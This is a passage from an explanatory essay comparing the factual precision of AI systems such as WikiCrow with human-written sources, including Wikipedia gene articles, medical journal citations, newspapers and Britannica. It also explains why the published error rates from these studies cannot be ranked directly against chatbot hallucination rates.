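In one comparison, Min and colleagues found that biographies from all 12 models were substantially less factual than human-written ones. But the human texts had a large advantage, because they came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and the study checked them against Wikipedia.

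Skarlinski and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2024. They used PaperQA2, the system that was more precise than biologists on multiple-choice questions, to build WikiCrow, which writes encyclopedia articles about human genes. WikiCrow wrote 240 articles on genes that already had a full Wikipedia article. The researchers sampled 375 statements from the two sets of articles, shuffled them, and gave them to experts who didn't know the source of each. The experts set aside some statements as invalid, leaving 340.

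| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Valid statements | 171 | 169 |
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Precision among cited statements | 86.1% | 71.2% |

WikiCrow did better on every line. Its articles were also longer, averaging 1,219 words against 890, so it didn't gain precision by writing less.

Here too, an "unsupported" statement may be true. Skarlinski and colleagues examined the 23 unsupported statements from WikiCrow and the 42 from Wikipedia. The problem was attribution in 10 of the WikiCrow statements and 16 of the Wikipedia ones. Either another source in the article probably supported the statement, or the citation was too broad, such as a link to the front page of a database. One WikiCrow statement was trivial. The other 12 from WikiCrow and 26 from Wikipedia had reasoning problems, meaning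 that they contradicted their sources, went too far beyond them, or had no support in any source the article cited.

If only the reasoning problems count as errors, precision among cited statements rises to about 93% for WikiCrow and 82% for Wikipedia, and WikiCrow's lead shrinks from about 15 points to 11. These figures may still understate how many cited statements are true, because a statement can be correct even if no listed source supports it. They also exclude statements without citations, and Wikipedia had about four times as many of those as WikiCrow.

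The comparison has other limits. Skarlinski and colleagues, who built WikiCrow, sorted the errors into types themselves. The graders also judged different statements from each source about the same genes, so one source's statements may have been easier to get right. Most important for the claim about experts, anyone can edit Wikipedia. Biologists surely wrote some of its gene articles, but others may have had few knowledgeable readers. The result shows that a good system with access to papers was more reliable than a widely used human reference work on an obscure subject, but not how often a geneticist would be wrong in an article on a gene she studies.

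### Medical journals, newspapers and *Britannica*

Researchers were auditing human writing long before chatbots existed. Three of the best-known audits examined medical journals, American newspapers and encyclopedias.

Experts write medical papers for other experts, usually with time to check their work and reviewers to catch mistakes. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 studies of how accurately such papers represent the works they cite, and estimated that 25.4% of citations contained an error. In 11.9% of citations the error was major, which typically means that the cited work contradicts the statement or doesn't support it. Their *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025) put the total at 16.9%, with about half of the errors major.

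In *Accuracy Matters*, Maier (2005) surveyed 4,800 people whom 14 newspapers had cited as sources about the stories that cited them. The sources found errors in 61% of local news and feature stories. Studies of this kind count wrong names and numbers as errors, along with matters of judgment such as a quotation out of context or a story that overplays its subject.

*Nature* compared *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with Wikipedia in 2005. As Giles reported in *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, expert reviewers read pairs of science entries without knowing which encyclopedia each came from, and returned 42 usable reviews. They found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia, about four per entry, and 123 in *Britannica*, about three per entry. They also found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, such as a misunderstanding of an important concept. *Britannica*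 objected in 2006 that some reviewers had seen extracts instead of complete entries and that many of the errors were not errors, but *Nature* stood by its report.

| | What the auditors counted | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical journals | Citations whose source doesn't properly support the statement | Researchers who read the source | 25.4% of citations (11.9% major) |
| Newspapers | Stories with at least one error of fact or judgment | People cited in the story | 61% of stories |
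| Encyclopedias | Factual errors, omissions and misleading statements | Experts on the topic | About 3 per *Britannica* entry, 4 per Wikipedia entry |

These results make it hard to believe that experts almost never publish false claims. The rate of false claims could still be low, though, because none of the three measures precision directly.

### Why these rates can't be ranked against chatbots

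The 61% figure that makes newspapers look least accurate is the share of stories with at least one error. If each story contained 30 checkable claims and errors occurred independently, an error rate of about 3% per claim would produce that figure. ChatGPT's figures also depend on whether claims or whole replies are counted. For o3, OpenAI found an error of some kind in 12.7% of claims and a major error in 22.0% of replies.

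The encyclopedia error counts don't include the total number of claims, so they can't be converted to precision. Three errors would give a precision of 94% in an entry of 50 claims and 99% in an entry of 300. Some of the problems counted were omissions, which a FActScore of the same entries would not have included because it measures only the precision of the claims made.

The people who judge these texts also differ in what they notice and what they want. A politician who dislikes a story may see distortion in a fair summary, and someone cited for a single remark may not know about errors elsewhere in the article. The expert reviewers could use everything they knew, but the annotators in 2023 had to mark a true claim as unsupported if Wikipedia didn't contain it.

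The closest match seems to be between HalluHard and the studies of medical journals, since both check whether a cited source supports a statement. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search failed on 29.2% of the medical claims, and journal authors got 25.4% or 16.9% of their citations wrong. The journal authors' error rates are lower, but the figures are not directly comparable. HalluHard counts a wrongly described source as a failure, while studies of quotation accuracy usually treat mistakes in the reference itself as a separate problem. HalluHard's questions are also difficult by design, whereas journal authors choose their own subjects and may have worked on a paper for months. The model had to cite something for every factual claim in a reply written on demand. Some of these differences favor the people and others may favor the model, and the net effect can't be worked out from the published rates.

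A direct test would give specialists and a chatbot the same questions, let both omit anything they doubted, and have the same graders check the claims without knowing who wrote them. WikiCrow's evaluation used matched topics and blind graders. To test the claim about experts, someone would have to repeat that evaluation with articles by geneticists instead of Wikipedia articles.
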